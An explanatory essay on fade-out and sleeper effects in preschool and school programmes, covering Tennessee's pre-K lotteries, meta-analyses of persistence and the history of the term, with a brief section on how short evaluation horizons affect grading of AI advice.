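# Fade-out and sleeper effects in social and educational programmes, and what they mean for AI advice graded on early results

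## What are fade-out and sleeper effects?

Children who attended Tennessee's public preschool programme started school ahead of children who had missed out on a place, but had fallen behind them by sixth grade. In Boston, children who won a preschool place in a lottery did no better on elementary-school tests than children who lost, yet they were more likely to go to college.

Tennessee's result is an extreme case of fade-out, the shrinking of a programme's effect after the programme ends. Boston's result is a sleeper effect, which appears after earlier measurements showed no effect or one that had faded. Researchers have reported fade-out for maths curricula, reading tuition and training in social skills. They have reported late benefits less often, partly because few studies follow participants long enough to detect them.

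Neither pattern fits easily with the theory behind most such programmes, which the economists Flavio Cunha and James Heckman summarise as "skills beget skills". A child who learns to decode words early gets more out of every later reading lesson, so an early lead should last or even grow. On that view, Tennessee's children should have stayed ahead, and Boston's had no lead in test scores to build on. Hart, Bailey and colleagues open their review of American trials, *Childhood Interventions and Life Course Development* (2025), with the Boston finding (Gray-Lobe and colleagues, 2023), which they consider sound in method but hard to explain.

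### Measuring an effect

Most of the evidence comes from randomised trials, in which researchers assign people by chance to a programme or a comparison group so that they can attribute later differences to the programme. A lottery for scarce places allows the same comparison.

Nobody can observe how a particular child would have fared without the programme, so researchers use a comparison group instead, as Bailey, Duncan and colleagues (2020) explain in *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects*. The measured effect therefore depends partly on what happens to the comparison group. If the children who lost the lottery find another preschool, or their school gives them extra reading help, the measured effect will be smaller even though the programme has not changed.

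Tests use different scales, so researchers convert the difference between the groups into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread. Watts, Hart and Bailey (2025), in *How General is Educational Intervention Fadeout?*, prefer this version of the effect size:

effect size = (programme group's mean − comparison group's mean) ÷ comparison group's standard deviation

Watts and colleagues divide the difference between the two groups' averages by the comparison group's standard deviation (SD), because a programme might itself widen or narrow the spread of scores among the children who take part. Suppose a test has an SD of 15 points, and the programme group averages 104.5 against 100 for the comparison group. The effect is 4.5 ÷ 15, or 0.30 SD. With bell-shaped scores, that would lift a child from the middle of the comparison group to about its 62nd percentile. Watts and colleagues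 also report every effect so that a positive number means a better result, so a fall in teenage drinking counts as a gain.

The posttest is the measurement taken when a programme ends, and a follow-up is any measurement taken months or years later. The persistence rate is the share of the posttest effect that remains at follow-up. If a programme raises maths scores by 0.30 SD at posttest and the effect a year later is 0.10 SD, then 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or 33%, has persisted and 67% has faded. Some researchers use "fade-out" only for effects that have vanished. Bailey and colleagues use it for any decline after treatment ends, which seems more useful because an effect can fade and still partly persist.

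A persistence rate has to be read alongside the effect sizes. An effect that drops from 0.06 to 0.03 SD has a higher rate (50%) than one that drops from 0.60 to 0.20 SD (33%), though the second programme still leaves children much further ahead. The rate is also undefined when the posttest effect is zero, so it can't be calculated for a benefit that first appears in adulthood.

Fade-out can happen because children in a programme forget what they learned, or because the comparison group catches up. Bailey and colleagues illustrate the second case with Building Blocks, a preschool maths curriculum. Researchers tested it on 834 students in 30 schools in low-income neighbourhoods of Buffalo and Boston, randomly assigning which schools got it. At the end of preschool the programme children led by 0.63 SD, a large effect. About 40% of that lead was left by the end of first grade, and almost none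 by fourth grade. Both groups got better at maths between preschool and the end of first grade, but the comparison children improved faster. Bailey and colleagues think this is probably the usual form of fade-out in early-childhood programmes that teach academic skills. A parent or teacher who watched only the programme children would have seen them improve steadily and would not have noticed the fade-out.

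Tracking only the treated group can also make sleeper effects appear where there are none. *Sustained improvements by behavioural parent training for children with attention‐deficit/hyperactivity disorder*, a meta-analysis, pooled the results of many studies to examine what happened after the training ended. Among results that tracked treated families alone, 11% had the shape of a sleeper effect, compared with 3% of results that measured treated families against comparison groups. The two sets of results may differ in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if some of the late improvement came from children growing up.

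### The paths an effect can take

Hart and colleagues describe several paths an effect might take from the end of a programme into adult life. The table below adds reversal to cover the Tennessee result. Its numbers, in standard deviations (SD), are invented and only illustrate the shape of each path.

| Path | Posttest | One or two years later | Adulthood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full persistence | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
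| Growth | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Partial fade-out | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Full fade-out | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Reversal | 0.30 | 0.00 | −0.10 |
| Sleeper effect | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15 |
| Fade-out, then re-emergence | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.15 |

On the most optimistic reading of "skills beget skills", a programme's effects should persist in full or grow. Hart and colleagues suspect that such hopes have driven many of the long follow-up studies, partly because researchers need some optimism to raise the money for them. In the meta-analysis of parent training, the large majority of effects did last from the end of the course to the follow-up.

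*Do the Effects of a Preschool Language Intervention Last* (Hagen, Rogde and colleagues, 2025) gives a recent Norwegian example of full fade-out. The researchers followed children who had received extra language teaching at age four or five because their vocabulary lagged behind their peers'. Seven months after the programme, in first grade, the children still had their gains in spoken expression, and those who had started out weakest had kept the most. Four years after the programme, the difference between the groups was negligible. If the researchers had stopped at seven months, they would have reported a lasting effect.

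The effects of Fast Track, an American programme, faded and then partly returned. The programme gave behavioural and academic help to a randomly chosen group of first-grade boys with conduct problems. According to Bailey and colleagues, the boys became less aggressive and got on better in class during elementary school. In their teens, only the boys who had been at highest risk still showed much benefit, but some of the lost effects reappeared when the participants were in their mid-twenties.

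Bailey and colleagues call this re-emergence, but only when the effect returns in the same domain. They use "emergence" when effects on some outcomes fade and effects on related but distinct outcomes appear later, such as when a lead in test scores fades but earnings are later higher. They think emergence is more common than re-emergence among intensive programmes with many parts. The distinction matters because earnings can't be measured until the children grow up. Test scores at the end of preschool are a near-term indicator, a measure available soon after the programme, while adult earnings, health and crime are long-run outcomes, the results that ultimately matter. Most reported sleeper effects in education involve a switch from near-term indicators to long-run outcomes. In the Boston study, for example, the benefit appeared in college attendance rather than in the recovery of a lost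 lead in test scores.

A similar switch, from one outcome at posttest to another at follow-up, can make fade-out look worse than it was. Fade-out means that an effect on the same outcome shrinks over time, while failure to transfer means that the effect doesn't extend to a different outcome. Suppose a programme teaches children letter sounds. If a year later they know letter sounds no better than the comparison group, the effect has faded. If they still know letter sounds better but cannot read a story any better, the effect has persisted but failed to transfer. Researchers who test letter sounds at posttest and reading comprehension at follow-up cannot tell which of these happened. Watts and colleagues therefore base their main estimates on effects that researchers tracked with the same measure of the same skill over time.

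Whether a programme's effects fade out can depend on which outcome is measured. REDI, a preschool programme discussed in *How a Preschool Intervention Affected High School Outcomes*, improved children's vocabulary and knowledge of print, but those gains faded after the children moved to elementary school. Its social and emotional benefits lasted to the end of elementary school.

### Where the term "sleeper effect" comes from

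The term "sleeper effect" comes from research on propaganda. During the Second World War, the psychologist Carl Hovland and colleagues studied how army films affected American soldiers' opinions. In one study, soldiers watched a film from the series *Why We Fight* and reported their opinions either five days or nine weeks later. According to Kumkale's encyclopedia entry *Sleeper Effects*, the film appeared to have had no effect after five days. After nine weeks, viewers' opinions had moved towards the film's message, while the opinions of soldiers who had not seen it had not changed. This was surprising because persuasion normally wears off. Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield published the finding in 1949 and named it the sleeper effect.

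Of the four explanations originally offered for the sleeper effect, the one that caught on was about memory, according to *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988). On this account, a viewer who distrusts the source of a message holds back from believing it, but later remembers the message and forgets the source, and so loses the reason for holding back. Hovland and Weiss (1951) tested this by giving people identical texts attributed to trustworthy or untrustworthy authors. Most participants could still name the source at the later measurement, so simple forgetting could not explain the effect. They proposed instead that the link between message and source weakens, so that people can recall the source when asked but no longer think of it when they think about the topic.

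The term soon came to be used more loosely. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, separate an absolute sleeper effect, in which a distrusted message becomes more persuasive over time, from a relative one, which can arise just because a distrusted message loses less of its influence than a trusted one. They also exclude cases where a message first pushes people away from its conclusion and their opinions then only return to where they began. The looser definition allowed weak evidence to count as support. Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, pointed out that the 1949 report rested on only some of the opinion questions the soldiers had answered, and that no later study had found a statistically significant rise for a distrusted source. They found none in their own seven attempts either, with 656 participants. Pratkanis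 and colleagues later obtained the absolute effect under narrow conditions. Participants had to note the message's important arguments, learn only afterwards that the source was doubtful, and rate the source's trustworthiness straight away.

Researchers in child development borrowed the term "sleeper effect" for something broader. Lancaster University's entry *sleeper effect* defines it as the claim that experiences during development can stay latent and become evident only at a much later age, perhaps not until adulthood. Hart and colleagues list some of the ideas behind this use. Jerome Kagan and Howard Moss suggested in 1962 that school might lead children to suppress traits that come out again later in life, and Kagan argued in 1971 that one underlying process can appear as different behaviour at different ages. *Early childhood education programs for improving the development and achievement*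 (Besharov, Call and Scott, 2020) summarises a version that Martin Woodhead described for preschool in 1988, in which early gains seem to vanish but lie dormant until the child's maturing or a change in surroundings brings them out.

In the persuasion experiments from which education research borrowed the term, the researcher knows that distrust of the source holds the effect back, and can add or remove that distrust. Nobody has observed the dormant gain in a preschool study. Besharov and colleagues note that researchers can only infer it from how the child does later, which makes the causal link hard to establish. So in education the term is best taken as a description of the measurements, which still need an explanation.

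### AI advice and the timing of grades

The timing of measurement also matters for artificial intelligence (AI) models, which people now ask about schools, jobs and social policy. Developers train these models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate or compare a model's answers, usually soon after reading them, and training moves the model towards answers that people rate highly. Developers and researchers may also judge a model by whether its users come back, or by how people who took its advice are doing some weeks later. Any such grade has an evaluation horizon, the time after which no further results count towards it. A horizon of a few minutes may be enough for a request to fix a computer program, because the user can run the program straight away. Advice on whether a city should pay for preschool places is harder to grade, since some of the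 results take fifteen or twenty years to appear. A grader who stopped at school entry would have marked up advice to copy Tennessee's preschool programme, and one who stopped at the end of elementary school would have marked down advice to copy Boston's.

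## How much of an educational programme's effect is left after a year or two?

Six to twelve months after an educational programme ends, about two-thirds of its measured effect is left on average. After one to two years, the main estimate is a little over a quarter, though far fewer studies include follow-ups that late. Both figures come from a meta-analysis by Watts and colleagues, published as a working paper in December 2025.

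The paper covers 87 comparisons between a programme and a control group, drawn from 69 studies, some of which tested several versions of a programme. The children joined between birth and age 14, and the average programme lasted about seven months. Roughly half of the programmes taught language or literacy and half worked on social and emotional skills, with some overlap. Others tried to prevent drug use or depression.

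### How Watts and colleagues matched outcomes over time

Watts and colleagues took their studies from eight earlier meta-analyses, on subjects ranging from phonics to risky behaviour in adolescence. They reviewed 305 studies and dropped 109 that had not assigned children at random and another 89 that had not measured the same children again at least six months after the programme ended.

They then paired each posttest result with later results on the same measure, which produced 461 matched outcomes, about half of them cognitive and most of the rest social-emotional. This excluded sixteen studies that had no outcome measured the same way both times.

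Across all 461 outcomes, the average effect at posttest was 0.30 SD. The table shows the average effects at follow-up. Its last column gives each one as a share of the average posttest effect for the same outcomes.

| Time since posttest | Outcomes | Average at posttest (SD) | Average at follow-up (SD) | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 12 months | 431 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 68% |
| 1 to 2 years | 90 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 28% |
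| 2 to 3 years | 33 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 31% |
| 3 to 4 years | 30 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 29% |
| Over 4 years | 13 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 29% |

Measured against their own starting points, effects look flat from the second year on, at about 30%. They seem to recover from 0.07 to 0.14 SD in the follow-up column, but the outcomes that researchers were still tracking after four years had started at 0.49 SD, well above the average. If the flat pattern held, it would be encouraging, because it would mean that most fade-out happens early and then stops. But each of the last three rows has only 13 to 33 outcomes, so this is only weak evidence.

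The figure for one to two years also depends on how the studies are weighted. The main analysis gives more weight to more precise estimates. When Watts and colleagues weighted by sample size instead, the average effect on the same 90 outcomes fell from 0.26 to 0.16 SD, leaving about 60%. With no weighting, it fell by half, from 0.20 to 0.10 SD. The share left at six to twelve months varies much less, between 68% and 74% across the three methods. That share is also not far from an earlier result for reading programmes alone, cited in *Timing Matters*, a review of research on reading progress. There, the average effect fell from 0.37 to 0.22 SD after about 11 months, leaving 59%.

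### Forecasting a follow-up effect

An official can't rely on an average to predict what will happen in one programme. Suppose a reading scheme raises scores by 0.50 SD in one town, and a year later 0.25 SD is left. In a second town the same scheme has just raised scores by 0.20 SD. *Predicting Persistence and Fadeout Across Multi-Site RCTs of an Early Childhood Mathematics Curriculum Intervention* (Watts, Botvin and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to distinguish two kinds of fade-out. If effects shrink by a fixed amount each year, the second town's effect will be −0.05 SD after a year, slightly worse than with no scheme, but if they shrink by a fixed proportion, it will be 0.10 SD.

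The meta-analysis of 87 trials points to something close to proportional loss. Watts and colleagues plotted the follow-up effect of each of the 431 outcomes measured at six to twelve months against its posttest effect, and fitted a straight line:

follow-up effect = 0.06 + 0.46 × posttest effect

The slope, 0.46, is the share of a difference at posttest that remains at follow-up, which Watts and colleagues call the conditional persistence rate. If one programme beats another by 0.10 SD at posttest, it should still be ahead by about 0.046 SD some months later. The other 54% of the difference fades (Watts and colleagues report 56%, which doesn't match the slope).

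The intercept, 0.06, is the follow-up effect to expect when the posttest effect is zero. Programmes can help in ways that the posttest doesn't measure. A reading course might leave vocabulary unchanged on the day it ends but get children reading at home, which might improve their vocabulary over the following months.

For a programme with a posttest effect of 0.30 SD, the forecast at follow-up is 0.46 × 0.30 + 0.06, or about 0.20 SD. For one with a posttest effect of 0.15 SD, it is 0.46 × 0.15 + 0.06, or about 0.13 SD. The larger effect keeps 66% of its size and the smaller one 86%. Small effects seem to last better because the constant 0.06 makes up nearly half of the smaller forecast but less than a third of the larger one. The first programme still has the larger effect at follow-up, and Watts and colleagues expect that a stronger version of the second would fade more.

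The summary "46% persists" is misleading because the formula adds an intercept to what the slope carries over, so a programme with an average effect keeps about two-thirds of it. Watts and colleagues suggest halving the posttest effect as a rule of thumb, but for an effect of 0.30 SD that gives 0.15, well under the 0.20 from their own formula.

The intercept of 0.06 is weak evidence for sleeper effects. Taken literally, it implies that any effect below about 0.11 SD will grow after the programme ends, but measurement error can produce the same pattern. Some programmes that helped will show no effect at posttest by chance, and their benefit will seem to emerge only when researchers measure again. Watts and colleagues accept that part of the intercept may reflect error or the peculiarities of individual studies, in which case that part may not recur when someone repeats the programme elsewhere.

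The Building Blocks maths curriculum has been tested in many places, so it can be used to check the formula on a single programme. Watts, Botvin and colleagues combined four trials of it, covering 3,381 children in 166 schools, and treated each of 41 groups of matched schools as a small experiment. The average effect was 0.26 SD at the end of preschool and 0.10 SD a year later. The slope was 0.40, close to the 0.46 from the larger collection, but the intercept was near zero. For a posttest effect of 0.26 SD, the general formula predicts a remaining effect of 0.18 SD, almost double the 0.10 SD observed.

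In ten of the 41 groups, the programme children did worse than the comparison children at posttest. These groups followed much the same line as the others, so early harm seemed to shrink as early benefit did. But the slope is imprecise. Leaving out one site at a time gave slopes from 0.28 to 0.54, and the slope was no longer statistically significant under a stricter correction for all the data coming from five sites.

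Forecasts get much worse after the first year. For follow-ups at one to two years, Watts and colleagues estimate a slope of 0.17 and an intercept of 0.02, neither statistically distinguishable from zero. The true slope could plausibly be anything from zero to about 0.4. Bailey, Watts and Hart (2026), writing for a general audience in *Education Next*, nonetheless describe posttest size as a strong and consistent predictor of effects over the two years after a programme. Their data support this for the first year but can't show that a programme with a bigger posttest effect will still have the bigger effect in the second.

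### Can anyone tell in advance which effects will last?

When a programme's effects fade, researchers often suggest that it started too late, was too short, covered too little or left out the parents. They usually offer these explanations in a paper's discussion section, after seeing the results. Watts and colleagues tested whether such features help to predict which of two programmes with the same posttest effect will have the larger effect six to twelve months later.

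They tested twelve features. The table covers eight of them and gives the slope for programmes with and without each one. A slope of 1 would mean that differences at posttest carried over in full.

| Feature | Slope with it | Slope without it |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 7 or younger | 0.33 | 0.56 |
| Lasted seven months or more | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Involved parents | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Added time to the school experience | 0.24 | 0.48 |
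| Targeted both cognitive and social-emotional skills | 0.15 | 0.49 |
| Chose children by ability or need | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Taught language or literacy | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Taught social-emotional skills | 0.38 | 0.50 |

No type of programme came close to keeping its full effect. Contrary to popular expectation, programmes that started early, ran for longer, involved parents or covered more ground kept slightly less of their effect, if anything. Only the differences for age and breadth were statistically significant, and neither remained so after correction for the twelve tests. The difference for age also changed direction in the second year.

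The age difference also matters less than it appears from the slopes alone, because programmes for younger children had a higher intercept (0.11 against 0.03). For a posttest effect of 0.30 SD, the forecast at follow-up is about 0.21 SD for the younger group and 0.20 SD for the older group.

Persistence varies widely between studies. The slopes had a standard deviation of 0.24 around their average of 0.46, so values from about 0.2 to 0.7 were common. The features barely explain this variation. The standard deviation of follow-up effects between studies was 0.23 SD before any predictors went into the model, 0.11 after accounting for the posttest effect, and 0.12 after adding all twelve features. Some of the tests were weak, since only 5% of the outcomes came from programmes that added school time. Watts and colleagues could not include pupils' backgrounds because too few studies described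 them.

Narrower ideas about which effects last have done no better. Some reading researchers expect more lasting gains from "unconstrained" skills such as vocabulary, which keep growing through life, than from "constrained" ones such as knowing the alphabet, which nearly every child soon masters. Rosengarten, Hart and colleagues (2024), in *Using Meta-Analytic Data to Examine Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts*, found no sign of this six to twelve months after programmes ended, and in some versions of their analysis the constrained skills lasted slightly better. In the Building Blocks trials, Watts, Botvin and colleagues used observers' ratings of how well and how often teachers taught maths. After accounting for the posttest effect, they found that a bigger improvement in teaching did not predict a more lasting gain. But the more the comparison children learned in the following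 year, the less of the programme's effect remained.

Watts and colleagues also found that, of 199 effects above 0.20 SD at posttest, 37 (19%) were at least as large at the follow-up six to twelve months later. They list all 37 and see no pattern in them. The list includes lessons on depression, reading tuition, memory training and a scheme to stop Alaskan children inhaling solvents.

Some effects are probably on that list by chance. Twenty-two of the 37 come from comparisons with fewer than 130 children. In one test of a computer reading programme, with 50 children, the effect on word recognition rose from 0.28 SD to 1.31 SD in nine months, a change that is hard to believe is real. Chance can also make effects seem to fade. Some effects chosen for being large at posttest were large by luck, and those will tend to shrink when measured again, even if the children have lost nothing.

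### Do "soft skills" last longer?

A popular explanation for late benefits is that gains in test scores fade, while gains in "soft skills", such as self-control and getting on with others, last and help people in adulthood. James Heckman and Tim Kautz argued for this in 2013. The explanation is appealing because some programmes seemed to improve adult lives after their effects on test scores had gone, and something other than test scores must account for that.

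In the meta-analysis of 87 trials, programmes that taught social-emotional skills kept a larger share of their effect than other programmes did, but their smaller starting effects account for about half of the gap. On raw averages, the social-emotional programmes went from 0.20 SD at posttest to 0.18 SD at six to twelve months, keeping 90% of their effect. The other programmes went from 0.43 to 0.25 SD, keeping 58%. The forecasting formula predicts that smaller effects will keep a larger share. It gives 0.15 SD for the social-emotional programmes and 0.26 SD for the others, or 76% and 60% of their starting effects.

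Hart, Bailey and colleagues (2024), in *Fadeout and Persistence of Intervention Impacts on Social-Emotional and Cognitive Skills*, directly compared how well the two kinds of gains last, using an earlier version of the same data with 86 trials and 56,662 participants. They grouped the results by the skill measured rather than by the skill the programme set out to teach. For posttest effects of the same size, social-emotional and cognitive gains had faded by similar amounts after six to twelve months. At one to two years both had faded further, and if anything the cognitive gains had lasted better.

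Other reviews of social-emotional programmes also report fading. *Components Related to Long-Term Effects in the Intra- and Interpersonal Domains*, a meta-analysis of programmes taught to whole classes or schools, reports that the few studies with long follow-ups mostly show modest effects, smaller than the initial ones, especially among adolescents.

These results count against the simple version of the soft-skills account, in which social and emotional gains last while test-score gains fade. Hart (2025) concludes in *Understanding Child Skill Development by Examining Longitudinal Educational Intervention Impacts* that lasting social-emotional gains are unlikely to explain the benefits seen in adults, which average about 0.04 SD in Hart and colleagues' review of adult outcomes. A weaker version could still be true, because persistence rates don't measure how much the remaining gains matter.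 An extra 0.10 SD of self-control might help an adult more than an extra 0.10 SD of vocabulary.

Individual programmes can also differ from the average. The preschool programme REDI is among the 37 exceptions. Its effect on children's social competence grew from 0.21 to 0.30 SD in the year after the programme ended. Its social and emotional benefits lasted through elementary school, but its early literacy gains faded.

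### How much of the fade-out is real?

In the data that Watts and colleagues collected, less precise estimates of effects, which usually come from small studies, tended to be larger. An increase of 0.10 in the standard error, the usual measure of imprecision, was associated with an effect about 0.56 SD larger at posttest but only about 0.21 SD larger at six to twelve months.

Watts and colleagues suggest that small programmes may have larger effects because they can give each child more attention. But small studies may also be more likely to be published when they happen to get a striking result. In that case, the average of 0.30 SD at posttest is too high, and part of the later drop comes from more accurate estimates replacing lucky early ones. Watts and colleagues found little sign that researchers had adjusted their analyses to reach statistical significance. This is somewhat reassuring,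 but it can't show how many studies with disappointing results went unpublished.

*On the mechanisms of intervention effect fade-out* (Dietrichson, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether problems in measuring and estimating effects could account for fade-out. It analyses 677 effects from 42 studies of school programmes for pupils at risk of falling behind, all measured with standardised maths or reading tests. The researchers conclude that these problems explain only a small part of the fade-out, and that most of it reflects real changes in what pupils can do. The programme pupils went on learning, but more slowly than the comparison pupils. The study did not run an equivalent check on social and emotional skills, which researchers often measure with questionnaires.

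The shortage of long follow-ups is harder to correct for. Only 13 of the 461 outcomes were measured more than four years after the programme, and those 13 had unusually large effects at posttest. Researchers have more reason, and probably more money, to go back to a programme that worked than to one that seemed to do nothing. But a sleeper effect would have to appear in a programme with no effect at posttest, so the trials most able to reveal one are the least likely to have a long follow-up.

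## Which programmes turned out worse than their early results suggested?

A few programmes seem to have left participants worse off than if they had never joined, which goes beyond an early benefit fading to zero. The best-documented case is Tennessee's public preschool programme, which admitted some of its children by lottery. The evidence of harm is weaker for a counselling scheme for boys in Massachusetts and for subsidised childcare in Quebec. In Uganda, young people who received business grants lost most of their lead over the comparison group, but there is little sign that the grants hurt them.

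### Tennessee's preschool lotteries

The Tennessee Voluntary Pre-K programme began as a pilot in 1996 and went statewide in 2005. It offers four-year-olds from low-income families at least five and a half hours of teaching a day, in classes of no more than 20 with a licensed teacher and an assistant. In 2009 and 2010, 79 sites had more applicants than places, so researchers allocated the places by lottery. *Effects of a Statewide Prekindergarten Program on Children's Achievement and Behavior* (Durkin, Lipsey and colleagues, 2022) followed 2,990 of the applicants through state school records, including 1,852 who were offered a place and 1,138 who were put on a waiting list.

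The researchers could individually test only the 1,076 children whose parents consented. *Scaling up Pre-k Statewide* (Farran, Lipsey and Durkin, 2021) reports that at the end of the preschool year, children who had attended scored 0.32 SD higher on a combined measure of achievement than those who had not. Children who had started with low scores, or whose first language was not English, gained the most. Kindergarten teachers also rated the children who had attended as better prepared for school.

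An evaluator who reported at that point would have called the programme a success. In a comment published by Straight Talk on Evidence, a website that reviews trials of social programmes, Farran and Lipsey recall that the press, the public and their colleagues relished the early findings.

By the end of kindergarten, most of the lead was no longer statistically significant. In later years, nearly all the differences on these tests became slightly negative, though most were too small to distinguish from zero. Those results alone would suggest only that the comparison children had caught up. The evidence for harm comes mainly from the state's own tests, which more than 80% of the 2,990 children took in third and sixth grade.

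| State test | Effect of being offered a place (SD) | Effect of attending (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Third grade: reading | −0.06 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| Third grade: maths | −0.12 | −0.23 |
| Third grade: science | −0.10 | −0.19 |
| Sixth grade: English | −0.13 | −0.24 |
| Sixth grade: maths | −0.18 | −0.33 |
| Sixth grade: science | −0.13 | −0.25 |

The table has two columns of effects because the lottery did not fully decide who went to preschool. About 87% of the children with an offer attended, but so did 34% of those on the waiting list, mostly because places opened up later. An offer thus raised attendance by 53 percentage points. If the offer mattered only to children whose attendance it changed, the effect on those children was the effect of the offer divided by 0.53, or about 1.9 times as large. The effect of the offer is the safer estimate because it doesn't need that assumption.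 Straight Talk on Evidence calculates that, by this measure, the maths gap in third grade was about 13% of what a typical American child learns in that year.

Behaviour and attendance were worse too. By the end of sixth grade, 23.1% of the children with an offer had broken a school rule, compared with 18.5% of those on the waiting list. For major offences, such as fighting or theft, the figures were 13.7% and 10.9%. In sixth grade, 11.7% of the children with an offer were receiving special education, compared with 8.4% of those on the waiting list. Their attendance was slightly lower, at 97.1% against 97.5%. About the same share of each group had repeated a grade.

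When Durkin and colleagues filled in missing records with estimates, the effects on special education and major offences shrank and were no longer statistically significant, while the effects on test scores barely changed. The state also replaced its tests between the third-grade and sixth-grade measurements, so the evidence that the gap grew is weaker than the evidence that it existed. The researchers had not registered their analysis plan in advance.

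Analysts disagreed about how bad the third-grade results were. Watts, Duncan and Rivas used the same lotteries in *A Reanalysis of Impacts of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program* and found negative effects on third-grade scores that were mostly not statistically significant. They also found that the programme increased the use of special education but had little effect on behaviour, attendance or repeating a grade. At that stage, a cautious evaluator could reasonably have concluded that the early gains had vanished, and left open whether the programme had done harm. The sixth-grade scores make it harder to leave that question open.

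### The dispute over Tennessee

Meghan McCormick and JoAnn Hsueh, of the research firm MDRC, suggested in 2022 that many children on the waiting list had probably gone to other good preschools, such as those run by Head Start, the federal programme for poor families. If so, the trial was comparing one preschool with another. Farran and Lipsey (2022) replied in *Corrections and Concerns to McCormick and Hsueh, 2022* with interviews covering 306 children who had not attended the state programme. A parent, relative or someone else had cared for 63% of them in a home, while 13% had gone to Head Start, 16% to private centres and 5% to a mixture of the two. The interviews covered only children whose parents had consented, but if those children were representative, the main comparison was between state preschool and care at home.

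In the first year, the state allowed the researchers to ask parents for consent to the early tests only by post, and 24% agreed. In the second, parents could give consent as part of the application, and 68% did. Families on the waiting list were less likely to consent, so the lottery no longer guaranteed that the two groups were alike. Steven Barnett, who leads the National Institute for Early Education Research (NIEER) at Rutgers University, called this part of the study "compromised". The researchers reply that the two groups had similar scores and family backgrounds at the start.

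This objection weakens the evidence for the early gains more than the evidence for the later losses, because the state-test results did not depend on parents' consent. Separate evidence also supports the early gains. *Impact of the Tennessee Voluntary Prekindergarten Program on Children's Literacy, Language* (Pion and Lipsey, 2021) used the birthday cut-off for admission to compare children who had just finished the programme with slightly younger ones who were about to start. The gains compared well with those from similar studies of more than a dozen other states. Among children whose parents had consented, the estimated effect of attending on sixth-grade maths was also negative, at −0.23 SD, so the reversal did not come from switching between two sets of children.

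Critics have also blamed the programme's quality. It met nine of NIEER's ten quality benchmarks, and observers scored its classrooms at least as highly as those in other states' evaluations. But The Hechinger Report, an education news site, notes that 85% of the classrooms observed for a 2014 study fell short of "good" on a standard rating tool. Both can be true if most state preschools are mediocre. In *What does the Tennessee pre-K study tell us about public preschool programs*, Weiland, Bassok and colleagues (2022), who support public preschool, describe teaching in most large programmes as barely adequate.

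Poor quality can easily explain why a programme did no lasting good, but it can explain harm only if a year in the classrooms was worse for these children than the alternatives, which for most meant care at home. Farran believes it was, because the classrooms relied on whole-class teaching and strict control and left too little time for play. Barnett, interviewed by Chalkbeat for *Students who were part of Tennessee pre-K program continue to trail peers*, calls that diagnosis "purely speculative". He points instead to funding, which he puts at about half what a good programme needs, but says that nobody knows what went wrong.

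Barnett also suspects that the elementary schools played a part. In NIEER's *One Swallow Does Not a Summer Make* (2022), he notes that the preschool children arrived with an advantage in learning but were more likely to be placed in special education in kindergarten. Schools may have lowered their expectations of children who came with a special education label. Durkin and colleagues suggest a more ordinary explanation for the placements. Staff had an extra year to screen the preschool children, and a child who enters special education usually stays for several years. It is unclear whether preschool normally raises or lowers later placements. Early studies found reductions, but evidence from large programmes is mixed, according to *Special Education Outcomes for Students Attending a State-Funded Pre-K Program* (2026).

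Farran and Lipsey respond that both groups went on to schools and teachers of similar quality. That rules out worse schools as the explanation, but the same schools may still have treated the two groups differently. Among the 12% of children who had both a better school and better teachers, preschool did show positive effects in third grade. This suggests that later schooling matters, although the group is small and the researchers picked it out after the lottery.

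Researchers still disagree about how far the Tennessee findings apply to other programmes. Barnett accepts the findings, partly because an earlier, non-randomised analysis of state data had shown the same pattern, but he says no other preschool study has found it. Weiland and colleagues cite lasting benefits from programmes in Tulsa, New Jersey, North Carolina and Boston. More recently, *New 20-year study proves pre-K impacts a child's academic future* (Arean, 2026) described a study of 400,000 students in Miami-Dade County. Those who had attended public preschool did better through high school than those who had been in home-based childcare.

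Most of that evidence comes from studies without random assignment, and parents who seek out a preschool may differ from those who don't. Farran and Lipsey point to a randomised study in North Carolina that found negative effects by the end of kindergarten. Barnett answers that the Tennessee trial confirmed the result of a non-randomised study, which shows that such studies can be right. That is true, but one agreement is little evidence of how often they are wrong. The safest reading is that Tennessee's programme, as it ran in 2009 and 2010, left children worse off than the alternatives did, and that other programmes may not have the same effect.

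After the first negative findings, Tennessee passed a law in 2016 that required research-based curricula and teacher coaching in the programme. Nobody yet knows whether this helped, and NIEER (2026) has called for a new evaluation. In its latest review, NIEER found that the programme again met nine of ten benchmarks, the same score as when it began.

The children in the trial are now in their early twenties. The Institute of Education Sciences' *Children's Longitudinal Development from Pre-K through High School as Disrupted by COVID-19* (2021) describes a follow-up, funded until June 2025, that collected their graduation records and college-entrance test scores. The only publication it lists is the sixth-grade paper, and the study's website at Vanderbilt University also posts findings only through sixth grade. The high-school results could still show a late gain like Boston's, though in Tennessee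 it would follow worse test scores and more trouble at school.

### The boys of Cambridge and Somerville

Tennessee's children were only about twelve at the last published measurement. Joan McCord, a criminologist, followed the participants in a much older trial, the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, into middle age. The study was the idea of Richard Clarke Cabot, a Boston physician who thought that a steady adult friend could keep boys out of trouble. His staff matched boys in pairs by age, family background, temperament and apparent risk of delinquency, then tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get help. The main analyses cover 506 boys, or 253 pairs.

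Treatment began in 1939 and lasted about five years on average. Counsellors visited the boys' homes roughly twice a month. They arranged tutoring, medical care and places at summer camps, and encouraged the boys to join local clubs. The other boys got none of this from the study.

Edwin Powers and Helen Witmer reported the first full results of the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in *An Experiment in the Prevention of Delinquency* (1951). Many of the boys and their counsellors believed the programme had helped, but court and police records showed no clear reduction in delinquency. Neither the testimony nor the records gave evaluators at the time much reason to expect harm.

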